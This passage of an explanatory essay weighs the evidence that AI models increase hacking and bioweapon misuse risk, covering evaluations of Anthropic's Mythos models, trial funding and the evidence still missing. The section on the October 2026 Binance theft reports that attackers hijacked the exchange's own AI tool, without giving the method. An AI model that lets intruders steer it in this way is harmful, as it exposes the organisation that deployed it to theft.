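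Restricted access was never likely to last. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) explains that the agencies no longer think it is possible to keep these abilities from malicious people. In September Anthropic reported that two newer models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on the company's own hacking tests.

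### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found the hackers had prepared for months, using fake job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool belonged to Binance, that it was the only new element of the attack, and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft is weak evidence that AI makes hackers more dangerous, since they may not have needed a model to improve their own skills. It is better evidence for Hanna's concern about which systems companies connect to AI, because the tool gave the intruders something useful to hijack. North Korean hackers had also stolen about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025,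 so they were already capable of very large thefts.

To measure how much AI helped in a real attack, investigators would need to know what the attackers could have done without it. They can rarely find this out, so they may learn less from even a major crime than from a small trial with a comparison group.

### Who produced the evidence

Much of this evidence comes from companies that may gain from seeming powerful, or from people who work with those companies.

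| Evidence | Who produced it | Connection to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and protocol trials | Anthropic | Tested its own models |
| Written and computer tasks | Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities | Scale AI sells data and testing services to AI developers |
| Laboratory trial in Massachusetts | Hong and colleagues, mostly from the non-profit Active Site | An industry group paid part of the cost |
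| Protocol writing and simulated cyberattacks | UK AI Security Institute | A government body that works with companies to test their models |
| Review of Mythos | Epoch AI | Independent analysis, but some of the data came from Anthropic and its partners |

Ho and Berg point out that companies also have a reason to underreport dangerous abilities or test for them poorly, because a worrying result can mean costly safeguards and a delayed release. Since the conflict of interest can favour either alarm or reassurance, a reader who knows only that a company ran a trial can't tell which way the result is likely to be biased.

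The Massachusetts trial counts against the view that the AI industry pays only for frightening results, because its published result made the danger look smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication. Anthropic had announced its support in advance. The researchers registered their main measure before the work began, so they couldn't replace it with a more alarming one afterwards.

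Two claims have the most independent support. Government evaluators support the claim that models help non-experts write laboratory protocols, and both they and Epoch AI support the claim that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's judgement about how much its latest models would help an expert weapon-maker has much less independent support.

An independent laboratory trial would count heavily against critics who dismiss misuse if people with AI completed the work much more often than people without it. METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would clarify what the danger means for policy. A serious cyberattack would also count heavily against these critics if investigators could show that the attackers lacked the skill to carry it out without AI.

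Other results would count against the warnings. Researchers could repeat the Massachusetts trial with current models, practised users and enough people to detect a modest effect. If AI still made little difference, the fear of beginners with chatbots would look exaggerated. The test for hacking will come when anyone can download a model as good as Mythos. If successful attacks don't increase in the following year or two, either the warnings were wrong or the defenders used the extra time well. Researchers would have to compare well-defended organisations with poorly defended ones to find out which.

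The most important missing evidence is on trained biologists, whom the large laboratory trial left out. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run and wants researchers to start piloting them now.
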